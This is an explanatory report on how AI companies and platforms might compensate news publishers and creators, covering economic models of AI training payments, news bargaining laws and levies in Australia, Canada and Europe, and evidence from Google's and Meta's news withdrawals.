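Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator at 0 and the stronger at 1. If the weaker creator's quality is a and the stronger's is b, a customer at point x gets a − price − x from buying the weaker creator's work and b − price − (1 − x) from buying the stronger's. If the AI system has both creators' work to train on, it can match any taste exactly, and its quality is a base level plus the average of a and b.

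The platform sets one price for the work of both creators and another for AI output. Creators receive a fixed share of their own sales and bear a cost to stay on the platform. If they leave, they take their training data with them.

Without compensation, the platform keeps all the AI revenue. The weaker creator earns money only from her sales, and she stays only if her share of that revenue covers her costs. The platform would like to charge more for human work so that more customers choose AI output, whose revenue it doesn't share. But then she would leave, and the AI system would lose her training data. So the platform sets the price of human work just low enough for her to break even.

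With compensation, the creators also share part of the AI revenue. This more than covers the weaker creator's costs, so she stays even if nobody buys her work. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, and it raises the price.

The paper illustrates this with a stronger creator of quality 0.7, a weaker one of quality 0.4, a 30% share for creators and an AI base level of 0. Scaled up to 1,000 customers, with one unit of value set at $100, its formulas give these results:

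| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI output | $55 | $55 |
| Customers buying from the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers buying from the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers buying AI output | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
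| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total benefit to everyone | $51,900 | $54,400 |

The AI output is no better or cheaper with compensation. The creators lose about four-fifths of their customers only because their work now costs more. They still earn more, but customers lose because the platform charges them exactly what the AI output is worth to them. The total rises because AI output fits people's tastes better. The platform's profit falls, so in this example it would pay creators only if a law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, it would choose to pay, because keeping the weaker creator in business through sales would become too expensive.

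### Does this apply to newspapers?

The result depends on one company controlling the price of both human work and AI output. A newspaper that licenses its articles to OpenAI still sets its own subscription prices and still wants subscribers, so the mechanism doesn't apply to most news deals.

Google is a closer match because it decides how prominently to show links next to its AI summaries. If it needed publishers' fresh pages and paid for them directly, it would have less reason to keep those publishers in business by sending them visitors. The model covers prices, not the layout of search results, so this goes beyond it, but it is a reason to track publishers' traffic after Google signs a deal.

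Creators in the model can also withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues point out that a platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect sales even when it pays nothing for data. An AI company that has already copied an archive is in that position, but it still depends on publishers for current news.

The AI system also has to be easy to use. In the example, if customers had to spend effort worth more than about $36 to get what they wanted from AI output worth $55, the weaker creator would start selling again. Dividing the AI money by quality instead of equally moves income to the stronger creator without bringing back the weaker creator's sales. If the weaker creator's data adds very little to the AI system, her payment may no longer cover her costs.

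Most importantly, nobody in this model makes anything new. Both creators stay on the platform with the same work whether or not they are paid, so the paper leaves open whether income from training data would support new work once direct sales have shrunk.

### A bonus for work that people want

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who decide what to make. Each can produce something by hand, at a cost, that suits their own taste, or use an AI system for free and accept whatever kind of content it tends to produce. Without intervention, some niches get too much AI content while others get too little content, and audiences engage less.

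An item's earnings depend on the ratio of demand to supply in its niche, raised to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, an item in a niche with four times as much demand as supply earns 2, while one in a niche with four times as much supply as demand earns 0.5. The platform pays a flat bonus for every item that earns more than a set threshold. AI content is crowded into the same niches, so most of it earns less than the threshold. The bonus therefore mostly encourages people to make by hand what the AI system rarely produces. The platform doesn't need to detect AI content, and under fairly mild conditions no other bonus scheme would earn the platform more.

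This bonus depends on making something new, unlike a payment for an archive. It suits a platform like YouTube, which hosts the work and can measure what each item earns, better than it suits local news. A reporter takes about as long to cover a council meeting in a town of 5,000 as in a large city, but the town's story has far fewer possible readers and could easily miss a revenue threshold.

### A publisher that pays to hand over its data

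*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) describes a publisher that may do best by paying its AI rival. The publisher first decides how much of its data to share. The AI company then decides how much more data to buy from outside experts. Users go to the publisher only when the AI system lacks what they need.

In one example, the whole audience is worth 1 and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys the full set, wins every user and makes 0.68, while the publisher makes nothing. If the publisher shares 68% of its data, the remaining expert data is no longer worth buying, and the publisher keeps 32% of the users. Even if the publisher also pays the AI company 0.1 per unit of data, or 0.068 in all, it ends up with 0.252. The AI company makes 0.748, so both do better than with no sharing.

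The example assumes that experts can replace everything the publisher has, and that the AI company can use only a limited amount of data. Taitler and colleagues show that when the two sources overlap less, both sides can also gain from a deal in which the AI company pays. Experts could probably write a good explanation of a tax rule, but they can't report on last night's council meeting unless they were there. An AI company's threat to do without the publisher is therefore more believable for reference writing than for original reporting. The model includes only one AI company, so it doesn't cover what happens when several wait for each other to pay.

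### Royalties based on measured contribution

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing any money an AI company sets aside for writers using the Shapley value, a formula from 1953. Each contributor's share is the amount they add to the total when they join the others, averaged over every possible order of joining.

To calculate royalties using the Shapley value, the developer would train a separate model on each possible combination of owners' data and check how likely each model was to produce the answer the user received. The value of a combination is the logarithm of that probability. An owner's Shapley value is the average change in value when its data is added to the data of the owners who joined earlier, taken over every possible joining order. Each owner's share of the royalties is its Shapley value divided by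 the sum of all owners' Shapley values.

The local paper broke the story of the closed swimming pool, and a television station rewrote it. Suppose an AI answer about the closure is worth 12 cents, whether the AI system has either text or both.

| Order of joining | Paper adds | Station adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, then station | 12 cents | 0 |
| Station, then paper | 0 | 12 cents |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 cents | 6 cents |

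A simpler method, called leave-one-out, measures how much worse the answer gets when one source is missing. Here it would pay both outlets nothing, because either can replace the other. This is one reason Wang and colleagues prefer the Shapley value.

But an equal split isn't obviously fair either, since the station would have had no story without the paper. The formula is applied to the existing texts regardless of who did the reporting. The station could also increase its share by putting up a second copy under another name. There would then be three identical sources earning 4 cents each, and the station would collect 8 of the 12 cents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners could inflate their royalties by copying data, but leave the problem for later research.

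The AI developer would normally decide how much money to share. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula could set this amount too, by treating the developer as a contributor without whom the others produce nothing. With only the paper's story, the developer and the paper would get 6 cents each. With the station's version as well, the developer would get 8 cents and the two outlets 2 cents each. The outlets' combined earnings from a fact therefore fall as more of them carry it.

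Wang and colleagues tried their method on paintings, logos and text. For text they used a small language model and five sources. When the target was a medical abstract, a collection of such abstracts scored highest and full medical papers also did well. Wikipedia scored slightly above zero, and European Parliament proceedings scored below zero. When they generated logos for brands in none of the owners' collections, the owners received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it means paying people for output that has little to do with their work.

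Computing demands are another obstacle, because the number of combinations rises from 32 with five sources to more than a million with 20. Approximations need less computation, but Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners. That would leave out most local papers, or require them to join a collective and find some other way to divide its share.

### What the models cannot show

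None of these models can be used to calculate how much a particular AI company should pay a particular newspaper, because nobody has good figures for what each would lose without a deal. They are even less useful for estimating how much writing a payment would produce. Luo's, Taitler's and Wang's models all start from work that already exists. Sandrini and Somogyi's model and Chaimanowong's model let money change what people produce, but the size of the response comes from the chosen equations, not from observations of publishers.

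If AI companies paid American newspapers $100 million a year and a reporter cost $100,000 a year, the money could fund from zero to 1,000 additional reporters, depending on how the owners spent it. Only the accounts and staffing records of publishers that have received such payments can show whether the actual number would be closer to zero or to 1,000.

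## What the laws require: bargaining codes and levies in Australia, Canada and Europe

Laws that make platforms pay for news differ in what triggers the payment. Under Australia's 2021 code and Canada's Online News Act, platforms trigger it by carrying news. In the European Union, the trigger is reusing more than a very short extract of an article. Australia's newest law, which parliament passed on 20 August 2026, charges large platforms whether or not they carry news.

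### Australia's 2021 code

Australia passed its News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. The code puts no duties on a platform until the treasurer, the minister in charge of economic policy, designates it. Before doing that, the treasurer must give the platform 30 days' notice and consider whether it has far more bargaining power than Australian news businesses and whether its deals already contribute significantly to the news industry.

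If a platform were designated, news businesses could require it to negotiate. A business first has to register with the media regulator, which checks that it produces public-interest news for Australians, meets professional standards and earns more than A$150,000 a year. It can then notify the platform that it wants to bargain, and both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they can't agree on a payment within three months, they go to mediation, and if that fails, a panel of arbitrators picks one side's final offer.

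Each offer is a lump sum for two years. Suppose the panel thinks A$20 million would be fair. If a newspaper group asks for A$40 million and Google offers A$12 million, Google wins because its figure is closer. The group could have won by asking for A$25 million. The panel may change an offer only if both offers would seriously harm news coverage or consumers.

When choosing, the panel must consider what the news is worth to the platform (P in the bargaining formula), what the platform is worth to the publisher (N), and how the two would negotiate as equals. It must also consider the cost of producing the news, which the formula leaves out.

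No panel has ever done this, because no treasurer has designated a platform. Fortune (2021) reported that Google began signing deals before the code took effect, paying news outlets to supply its News Showcase product. Facebook signed deals too. The treasurer has to take such deals into account, so each one made designation less likely. Deals were also safer for the platforms, because a designated platform would have to bargain with every registered business that asked and warn publishers about major ranking changes, and could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. The threat of designation led to payments, but the platforms chose whom to pay.

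The code's weakness is that the duty to bargain covers only news that the platform makes available, including links and extracts. The code forbids a designated platform to treat publishers differently for taking part, so it can't drop only those that ask for money. But it can drop all of them, which leaves nothing to bargain over. The deals had a similar flaw. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2024) pointed out that they paid for the use of news in particular products, so Meta could get out of them by closing Facebook's News Tab. When Meta stopped renewing its deals in 2024, the treasurer could have designated it, but Meta could have responded by blocking news in Australia, as it had already done in Canada.

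### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's law, which took effect in December 2023, applies without a minister's decision. A search engine or social media service that makes news available must report itself to the CRTC, the broadcasting regulator, if its owner has global revenue of at least C$1 billion a year and the service has at least 20 million monthly users in Canada. The government expected only Google and Meta to qualify. Making news available includes helping people find it through an index or a ranking, so a link alone counts.

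A covered platform must bargain with any eligible news business that starts the process, alone or in a group. The Act allows 90 days for talks and 120 for mediation. After that, either side can ask for final-offer arbitration, limited to 45 days. A publisher could therefore expect a price within about eight and a half months.

Google has avoided this process through an exemption. The CRTC must exempt a platform whose agreements pay news businesses fairly, put an appropriate part of the money into news production, and benefit a wide range of outlets, including independent local and Indigenous ones. The regulations let a platform meet these conditions by paying a single collective that any eligible outlet can join. In November 2023 Google and the government agreed that Google would pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. Google chose the Canadian Journalism Collective to distribute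 the money, and the CRTC granted a five-year exemption in October 2024.

The collective pays newsrooms mainly according to how many hours their staff journalists work. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30% of the money and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at most 7%. Small outlets, which would probably negotiate badly with Google, get a share without having to negotiate.

Google negotiated the C$100 million with the Canadian government, without arbitrators, shortly after Meta removed news from its platforms. Officials had earlier estimated that the draft rules would cost Google C$172 million. For the newsrooms that receive the money, the exemption works much like a levy, except that Google could still avoid paying by removing news.

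### Europe's right for press publishers

Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets publishers decide whether online services may reproduce their articles for two years after publication, but it doesn't give publishers a right to demand talks. It doesn't cover hyperlinks, "very short extracts" or private use by individuals. Publishers must give authors an appropriate share of the income. A bare link that Canada's law would cover is therefore free in Europe, and a service that doesn't want to pay for longer extracts can stop showing them.

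France was the first to put publishers' right to charge into law, in 2019. Google replied that it would show extracts and small pictures from French publishers only if they let it do so for free. Most agreed, because a result without an extract attracts fewer clicks.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, changed this by treating Google's conduct as a likely abuse of its dominance in search. In April 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith and to keep showing the articles as before during the talks, so Google could no longer threaten to remove the extracts. In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying the order, partly because Google had steered the talks towards Showcase instead of discussing a separate price for the extracts. In 2022 Google made binding commitments to give publishers the data they needed to assess an offer, make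 that offer within three months, accept an outside monitor, and go to arbitration if talks failed.

The authority fined Google another €250 million in March 2024 for breaking some of those commitments. Some of the breaches concerned Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Google had used publishers' articles to train the model behind Bard without telling them or the authority. Until September 2023, it had also given publishers no way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in other Google services. Google did not contest the facts. The authority did not decide whether the publishers' right covers AI use, and it set no price for training or for chatbot answers.

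Italy went further than the directive by giving its communications regulator, AGCOM, a role in setting the price. If talks fail, either side can ask AGCOM to choose between their proposals, or to set an amount itself if neither fits its criteria. A publisher can receive up to 70% of the advertising revenue the platform earns from the publisher's articles, after subtracting what the publisher earns from visits the platform sends. The American estimate by Holder and colleagues does not make this subtraction.

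Meta challenged the Italian rules at the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2025 one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended upholding rules of this kind on two main conditions. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and a platform that doesn't use the articles must owe nothing. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the court adopts the second condition, platforms could still avoid paying by dropping the articles. In September 2019 the same court ruled that publishers couldn't enforce an earlier German version of the right, from 2013, because Germany had failed to notify the European Commission of the draft law.

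### Australia's levy: who pays and how much

Australia's News Bargaining Incentive is a levy that can be reduced by an offset. The Australian tax office's page *News bargaining incentive* gives its starting date as 27 August 2026, though it applies from the 2025–26 financial year. The 2021 code remains in force alongside it. A UTS article (2026) on the draft noted that payments under an arbitrated agreement would count towards the offset.

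According to *Australia* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, a corporate group owes the charge if it meets two tests. It must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. The law doesn't name any companies, but Maguire (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, expected it to capture Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn.

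The charge is 2.75% of a platform's Australian digital advertising revenue from two financial years earlier, so the platform knows its bill in advance and can plan its deals. A platform with A$1 billion of such revenue owes A$27.5 million. Each dollar it pays to a large news group cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar it pays to a small or medium one, broadly one with turnover below A$50 million, cancels A$2. It can cancel the full charge by paying A$18.3 million to large groups or A$13.75 million to small or medium ones.

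Tax widens the gap because platforms can deduct the cost of the deals but not the charge. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, A$18.3 million of deals would cost a profitable platform about A$12.8 million after tax, less than half the charge.

Two rules stop a platform from offsetting the whole charge by paying a single publisher. First, deals with one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge. In this example that is A$6.9 million, which the platform reaches by paying A$4.6 million to a large group or A$3.4 million to a small one. Second, the platform must make new payments to at least eight groups in the year. If it pays only seven, it gets no offset, owes the full A$27.5 million on top of those payments, and can't carry them forward to a later year.

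Parliament and the government changed these figures repeatedly, and some reports of the final vote still gave a rate of 2.5%. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a critique by an American technology trade group, traces most of the changes. The draft figures below come from PPC Land (2026), and the early August figures come from two AdNews articles, *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) and *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

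| | April 2026 draft | Early August plan | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue it applies to | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising | Australian digital advertising |
| Age of the revenue figures | Three years | Three years | Two years |
| Minimum number of news groups | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Most that one group can offset | 25% of the charge | 17% | 25% |
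| Charge cancelled by A$1 to a small group | A$1.70 | A$2 | A$2 |

The change in the cap favours large publishers. With a limit of 17%, a platform would have needed substantial deals with six groups to eliminate the charge. Nine and News Corp, two of the country's largest news companies, objected that this undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% limit. A platform can now eliminate the charge through deals with four groups, so the other four deals it needs can be very small. The tax commissioner might try to use the law's anti-avoidance rules against token payments, but the eight-group rule sets no minimum value for each deal.

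The higher offset for small publishers may also matter less to Google than it seems. PPC Land reports that search advertising in Australia came to A$8 billion in 2025 and that Google has 94% of the search market. If Google's share of the advertising is A$7 billion, its charge would be about A$193 million. To use the full quarter of the offset available for one small publisher, Google would have to pay that publisher A$24 million, about half the turnover of the largest business that qualifies as small or medium. Google would therefore need many small deals to offset the charge, and a few deals with large companies would be more convenient.

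### Deals bring in less than the levy

The Australian government wants platforms to make deals, and ministers said when the law passed that signing with at least eight news businesses would cost a platform less than paying the charge. The discount also means that news businesses as a group receive less from deals than from the charge. In the A$1 billion example, they get A$27.5 million if the platform refuses to deal, and between A$13.75 million and A$18.3 million if it clears the charge through deals. Maguire estimates that the charge could raise more than A$300 million a year across all platforms. Deals that cleared a A$300 million charge would be worth A$150 million to A$200 million to publishers.

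A publisher might still prefer a deal, because it can receive far more that way than from a shared fund. Gray (2026) reported in *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* that Damian Morgan, president of Country Press Australia, wants the money to come through agreements. His organisation represents about 240 local and regional papers. Agreements could also include things a levy can't, such as technical help or better placement.

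The offset gives a publisher less leverage than the bargaining formula suggests. In that formula, L is what the platform saves by signing with the publisher. For one news group in the A$1 billion example, L is at most A$6.9 million, a quarter of the charge. It is close to zero if another group would take its place, and a platform that needs eight partners can choose among many more. When the minimum was still six, Tim Duggan, chair of the Digital Publishers Alliance, worried that only a small number of large players would benefit, according to PIJI, a research body for public-interest journalism. Raising the minimum to eight helps two more groups per platform.

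Deals also leave publishers freer in how they use the money. According to the law firm JWS (2026), a payment can count if it is for producing or supporting news, or if it is connected with the platform making a publisher's news available online. A platform could therefore make the second kind of payment for articles that the publisher would have written anyway. Park, Howden and colleagues (2026), in their *Response to the exposure draft of the News Media Bargaining (Administration) Act*, recommended requiring multi-year deals, which would at least let an editor hire someone with reasonable confidence that the next year's money will arrive.

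### How newsrooms share the levy money

Under a companion law, the News Journalism Payments Act, any levy the platforms pay goes to news businesses. Julie Eisenberg, a UTS researcher, explained the formula in a UTS article (2026). The first 10 per cent is split equally between the national news agency, Australian Associated Press, and grants to publishers with revenue below A$150,000. Registered companies share the rest according to how many full-time-equivalent editorial workers they employ. The count includes eligible freelancers and people who find, check, report or edit core news, but excludes presenters and opinion writers. Workers at small, regional or diverse-community outlets count as 1.2 each.

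Suppose the fund receives the A$27.5 million from the earlier example and companies claim for the equivalent of 5,000 workers after weighting. After the 10% deduction, A$24.75 million remains, or A$4,950 per worker. A large company with 1,000 reporters and editors would get A$4.95 million, and a small city publisher with ten would get A$59,400. If every platform refused to make deals and the fund held A$300 million, companies would get about A$54,000 per worker.

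At that level the formula would reward hiring. A publisher that took on another reporter could expect roughly A$54,000 more the next year, an incentive that a lump sum for its archive would not provide. But the fund has a fixed size, so if every newsroom hired 10% more people, each would receive the same amount as before. Any extra payment to one publisher would come out of its competitors' shares, and some of the money might go to publishers that only relabelled existing staff.

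Recipients must also maintain their editorial staff numbers for the following year, with allowances for vacancies outside their control. This addresses the problem of publishers taking the money and then cutting staff, though compliance doesn't prove that they would otherwise have made cuts. Publishers disputed the rule during the consultation because they feared penalties for unexpected departures.

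These conditions don't apply if platforms make the deals the government wants. A platform that offsets its whole charge pays nothing into the fund, and no headcount rule applies to the money it pays publishers. Some publishers could also benefit twice, because the law doesn't stop a publisher that has a deal with one platform from claiming a share of another platform's levy. Eisenberg concludes that platforms can still choose who gains, because they decide whether to make deals or pay into the fund.

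### AI services are outside the levy

The law's definition of a search service excludes any that relies solely or primarily on a large language model. It still covers a search engine that uses one only to summarise its results. Google's advertising revenue from searches with AI Overviews should therefore count towards the charge, but Google pays no more for showing a summary than for showing links.

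ChatGPT and Claude appear to fall outside the charge, even when they look up news. KPMG describes the exclusion as covering stand-alone AI services that generate answers without an underlying internet search, which would leave some room to argue that chatbots that do search are not excluded. JWS describes the test as whether a service is primarily a language model, which leaves much less room for that argument. A chatbot that earned its money from subscriptions would incur no charge anyway, because the charge applies only to advertising.

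This gap could shrink the scheme over time. If a resident asks ChatGPT instead of Google when the town pool closes, Google may earn less advertising revenue and owe less, while OpenAI owes nothing. Google objected to the draft for leaving out OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Teng (2026). Google has an interest in its rivals paying too, but it's right that the levy treats similar uses of news differently. Park and colleagues asked the government to include AI platforms, but it did not.

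### What the levy charges for

Ministers defend the levy as payment for the use of news, but it is easier to defend as a tax that pays for reporting. Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino told an interviewer that the government had switched from total revenue to advertising revenue to target "the part of the business which uses the news" (Australian Treasury, 2026). Most advertising on Facebook, however, has little to do with journalism, and CCIA and Colangelo both object that a platform would owe the levy even if it carried no news.

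A tax of that kind could be much simpler. Eisenberg's colleagues at UTS argued from the outset for a platform tax, with the proceeds going to the whole news industry and no deals involved. It would have avoided the discount and the eight-group rule, and kept the staffing conditions on all the money. It would also have looked more like the digital services taxes the United States opposes, and Eisenberg suspects trade considerations helped shape the final design.

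Publishers' opinions of the law changed with how much it would make platforms pay. On 3 August Michael Miller, the head of News Corp in Australia, said the new rules would "gut the incentive" for platforms to sign fair deals. UTS (2026) reports that News Corp and Nine also doubted the government's forecast that the narrower revenue base would still yield A$200 million to A$250 million a year. The opposition Coalition then secured the rise from 2.5% to 2.75%, as its senator Sarah Henderson's *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism* describes, and Miller praised the law once it passed.

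### The American objection

Australia paused work on the levy in February 2025, two months after announcing it and before setting a rate, because President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries that tax or fine American technology companies (UTS, 2025). The government revived the plan that November and published a draft in April 2026, which the White House called "foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026).

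CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the levy breaches the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States by treating American companies worse than similar Australian ones. It also argues that the agreement forbids governments from making an advantage, such as a lower tax bill, depend on buying domestic content. Mulino replied that the law applies regardless of a platform's country of origin and "would stack up" against an American trade investigation (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*).

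His reply deals better with the complaint about nationality. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, and an Australian platform of the same size would owe the same charge, although none is that large. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about domestic content, because a platform can reduce its charge only by paying for Australian journalism. Removing that condition would defeat the purpose of the offset. A tax with no offset would avoid this complaint.

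After the vote, NetChoice, another American technology lobby group, called for an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. Country News reported that Americans for Tax Reform, a lobby group aligned with Trump, demanded higher tariffs on Australia.

The platforms' first tax returns under the law, for 2025–26, are due by the end of December 2026 and may bring in more levy money than later ones. Only deals completed before the end of a platform's reporting period can reduce its charge for that period, and the first period ended before parliament voted. Some platforms had few deals by then and can't add more for that year, although transitional rules let them count a wider range of payments, including some advertising they bought from news companies.

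## Platform withdrawals: what happened when Google and Meta removed news

Google and Meta have both responded to demands for payment by removing news. Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014. Meta, then called Facebook, blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021, and it has blocked news in Canada since August 2023. These withdrawals are the best evidence of how each side would fare without a deal, because researchers can measure how many readers publishers lose without the platform and how many users the platform loses without news.

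### Spain: a fee that nobody could waive

In 2014 Spain passed a law requiring any website that posted links with excerpts of news articles to pay the publishers a fee from January 2015. Publishers couldn't waive the fee. According to Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2016), this rule was meant to stop some publishers from making their own agreements with Google and putting their rivals at a disadvantage.

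The rule also barred the two sides from agreeing on a price of zero. Google News carried no advertising, so Google would have had to pay for every excerpt without earning anything directly from it. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014. Its search engine continued to list Spanish articles, so publishers could still reach readers through Google.

Calzada and Gil compared daily visits to Spanish news sites with daily visits to news sites in France, where Google News stayed open. Spanish visits fell by 11% relative to French visits. Sports sites lost the most, national and regional papers lost less, and business papers had no significant loss. Direct visits fell by 14%, even though losing Google News might have led readers to go straight to newspapers' front pages. Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News had made readers more aware of the outlets it listed.

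France is an awkward comparison for that winter because the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in January 2015 must have sent many people to French news sites, which would make the fall in Spanish traffic look larger than it was. The version of the study published in 2020 uses Italy as well as France and estimates the loss at 8% to 14%.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared people within Spain using browsing records from more than 100,000 users of Microsoft products who had agreed to share their data. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds and amounts of news after the shutdown, when neither had Google News, then compared what the two had read before it. Suppose both people viewed 100 pages a week on publishers' sites in February 2015, but in November 2014 the Google News user had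 viewed 110 a week and the other person 100. The extra 10 pages were probably due to Google News, provided that neither person's taste for news had changed in between.

The study found that losing Google News cut its users' page views on publishers' sites by about 10% and their total news reading, including the Google News page itself, by about 20%.

Athey and colleagues' 10% covers only people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's 11% covers all visits to Spanish outlets, so the two results are not as close as Athey and colleagues treat them. If Google News users made up 30% of publishers' page views, a 10% drop among them would reduce publishers' total page views by only 3%. The 11% figure is therefore probably too high for the whole industry, though both studies found that publishers lost readers.

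Small publishers lost most of these page views. Large publishers' total page views did not change significantly, because their home pages gained views while their articles lost them. Readers could replace some of the news they had found through Google News, but they read less breaking news, hard news, and news on subjects their favourite outlets covered poorly. The difference between large and small publishers may help explain why some of Spain's biggest publishers had supported the fee while an association of magazine and other periodical publishers opposed it. But the association of daily newspapers that had lobbied for the law soon urged the government to find a solution with Google.

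Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after the country adopted the European Union's version of the publishers' right, which let each publisher negotiate for itself. For seven and a half years, publishers had received neither readers nor fees from Google News. They lost more than Google did, because the service earned Google no advertising money.

### Germany: publishers that gave in

Germany's 2013 law let publishers charge for excerpts or license their articles for free. In October 2014 Google told German publishers that it would show only short excerpts of their articles unless they waived payment. More than 200 publishers refused, and they then faced pressure mostly from competitors whose fuller excerpts still appeared.

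Calzada and Gil found no significant overall loss for the publishers that refused. But visits to sites owned by Axel Springer, a large publisher that had campaigned for the law, fell by 7% in the two weeks it held out, and visits from search fell by 10%. Axel Springer and the others gave in, and Google kept the news without paying.

Publishers wanted the law mainly because of Google, but it also hurt smaller news aggregators that competed with Google and didn't get the same free licence. Athey and colleagues report that three of them, GMX, Web.de and T-Online, cut back or closed their news services.

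An American dispute also suggests that a platform can do without one supplier, even a big one. When Google News removed Associated Press stories during contract talks, its traffic held up, according to research by Chiou and Tucker (2015) that Calzada and Gil summarise. But its users went on to visit fewer news sites than users of Yahoo! News, which still had the stories.

### Australia: a short block that changed the law

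Facebook blocked news in Australia on 18 February 2021, while parliament was considering the bargaining code. Australians couldn't see or post links to news from any country, and people abroad couldn't see posts from Australian outlets. Facebook also blocked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, which made the public angrier and gave the company a reason to settle quickly.

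Five days later the government agreed to change the bill, and Facebook began restoring news that week. The changes added rules on notice and existing deals, and these rules later helped Facebook avoid designation under the code. Neither side clearly lost, since publishers got payments for a few years and Facebook could choose whom to pay. The block was too short to show whether readers would have formed new habits.

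Google had threatened to close its search engine in Australia a month earlier, but never did. It had lost little by closing Google News in Spain, whereas leaving Australian search would have lost it billions of dollars in advertising to Microsoft's Bing or another competitor. A platform's threat to withdraw is much more credible when it can remove news without removing the product that earns its money.

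In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian news publishers, saying that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. By then it had blocked news in Canada for seven months, and that experience suggested it didn't need news.

### Canada: what the publishers lost

Meta finished blocking news in Canada on 9 August 2023, soon after parliament passed the Online News Act. The block covers posts from Canadian and foreign outlets on Facebook and Instagram.

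The most widely cited figures come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024). The Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, gets part of its funding from the government department responsible for the Act. It compared Canadian news outlets' posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X from late May to mid-June 2023 with those from the same weeks of 2024. Engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell 85% on Meta's two platforms and about 43% across all five. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 no longer posted on any of the five.

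These comparisons have no control group. That hardly matters for the 85%, because Meta removed the posts and the drop was immediate. It matters more for the 212 silent outlets, some of which might have stopped posting anyway, and for the 43%, because other platforms were changing at the same time. For example, *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026), the Observatory's newer study of almost nine million posts, found that Canadian news organisations' posts on X fell by 55% after the start of 2023.

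An outlet that has stopped posting on social media may still publish on its own website. Many local papers had accounts only on Facebook, and a paper with two reporters has little reason to keep posting there if its readers can't see the posts.

The Observatory's estimate that Canadians see 11 million fewer news posts a day is also rough. The researchers couldn't count views, so they multiplied the lost engagement by ratios from American studies, 18 views per engagement on Facebook and 57 on Instagram. Canadian news posts may have had quite different ratios.

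Large outlets adapted much better than small ones. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024), a study of posts from June to December 2023, found that national outlets lost 64% of their Facebook engagement and local outlets lost 85%. National outlets probably kept more because readers outside Canada could still see their posts. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Like it or Not* (2025) looked at six of the biggest outlets with a politically central audience, including the CBC and the Toronto Star. TikTok's share of their engagement rose from 4.6% in January 2022 to 73.5% in July 2024, while their total engagement held roughly steady.

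That total may make the outlets look better off than they were, though. Half of their engagement came from 1,541 posts in January 2022 but from only 17 in July 2024, as a few viral videos replaced a wide range of stories. Local outlets, which rarely have the staff to make videos, didn't manage the same switch.

### Likes are not visits

The evidence on visits to publishers' own sites is much less clear. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* compares estimates from the analytics company Semrush for June 2023 and June 2024. Visits fell by 6.7% at the CBC and 27.8% at the Toronto Star, but rose by 12.3% at City News and 20.4% at the National Post. The Audit's blog post *The Online News Act Disaster That Wasn't* uses data from a different company, SimilarWeb, and finds that visits to six large outlets had risen by an average of 31.6% since June 2023, with the CBC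 up 62%.

The two companies disagree on whether the CBC gained or lost visitors, although they cover different periods. Both estimate traffic from samples of users, and neither set of figures has a control group, so it's hard to conclude much except that large outlets didn't lose anywhere near 43% of their visits.

*California's Proposed News Link Tax Now Resembles Canada's* (Harger, 2024) covers more outlets. Harger is an economist at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry lobby group that opposed a similar law in California. Visits to 100 leading Canadian outlets fell from 96.4 million in May 2023 to 86.4 million in September, according to SimilarWeb data. Visits from Facebook fell from about 5 million to about 265,000, which directly accounts for roughly half the drop. Harger suggests the rest could come from readers who forgot about an outlet once it disappeared from their feeds,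 but the amount of news may also have differed between May and September.

Facebook had supplied only about 5% of these outlets' visits overall, but a quarter of the outlets had relied on it for 10% or more of their visits.

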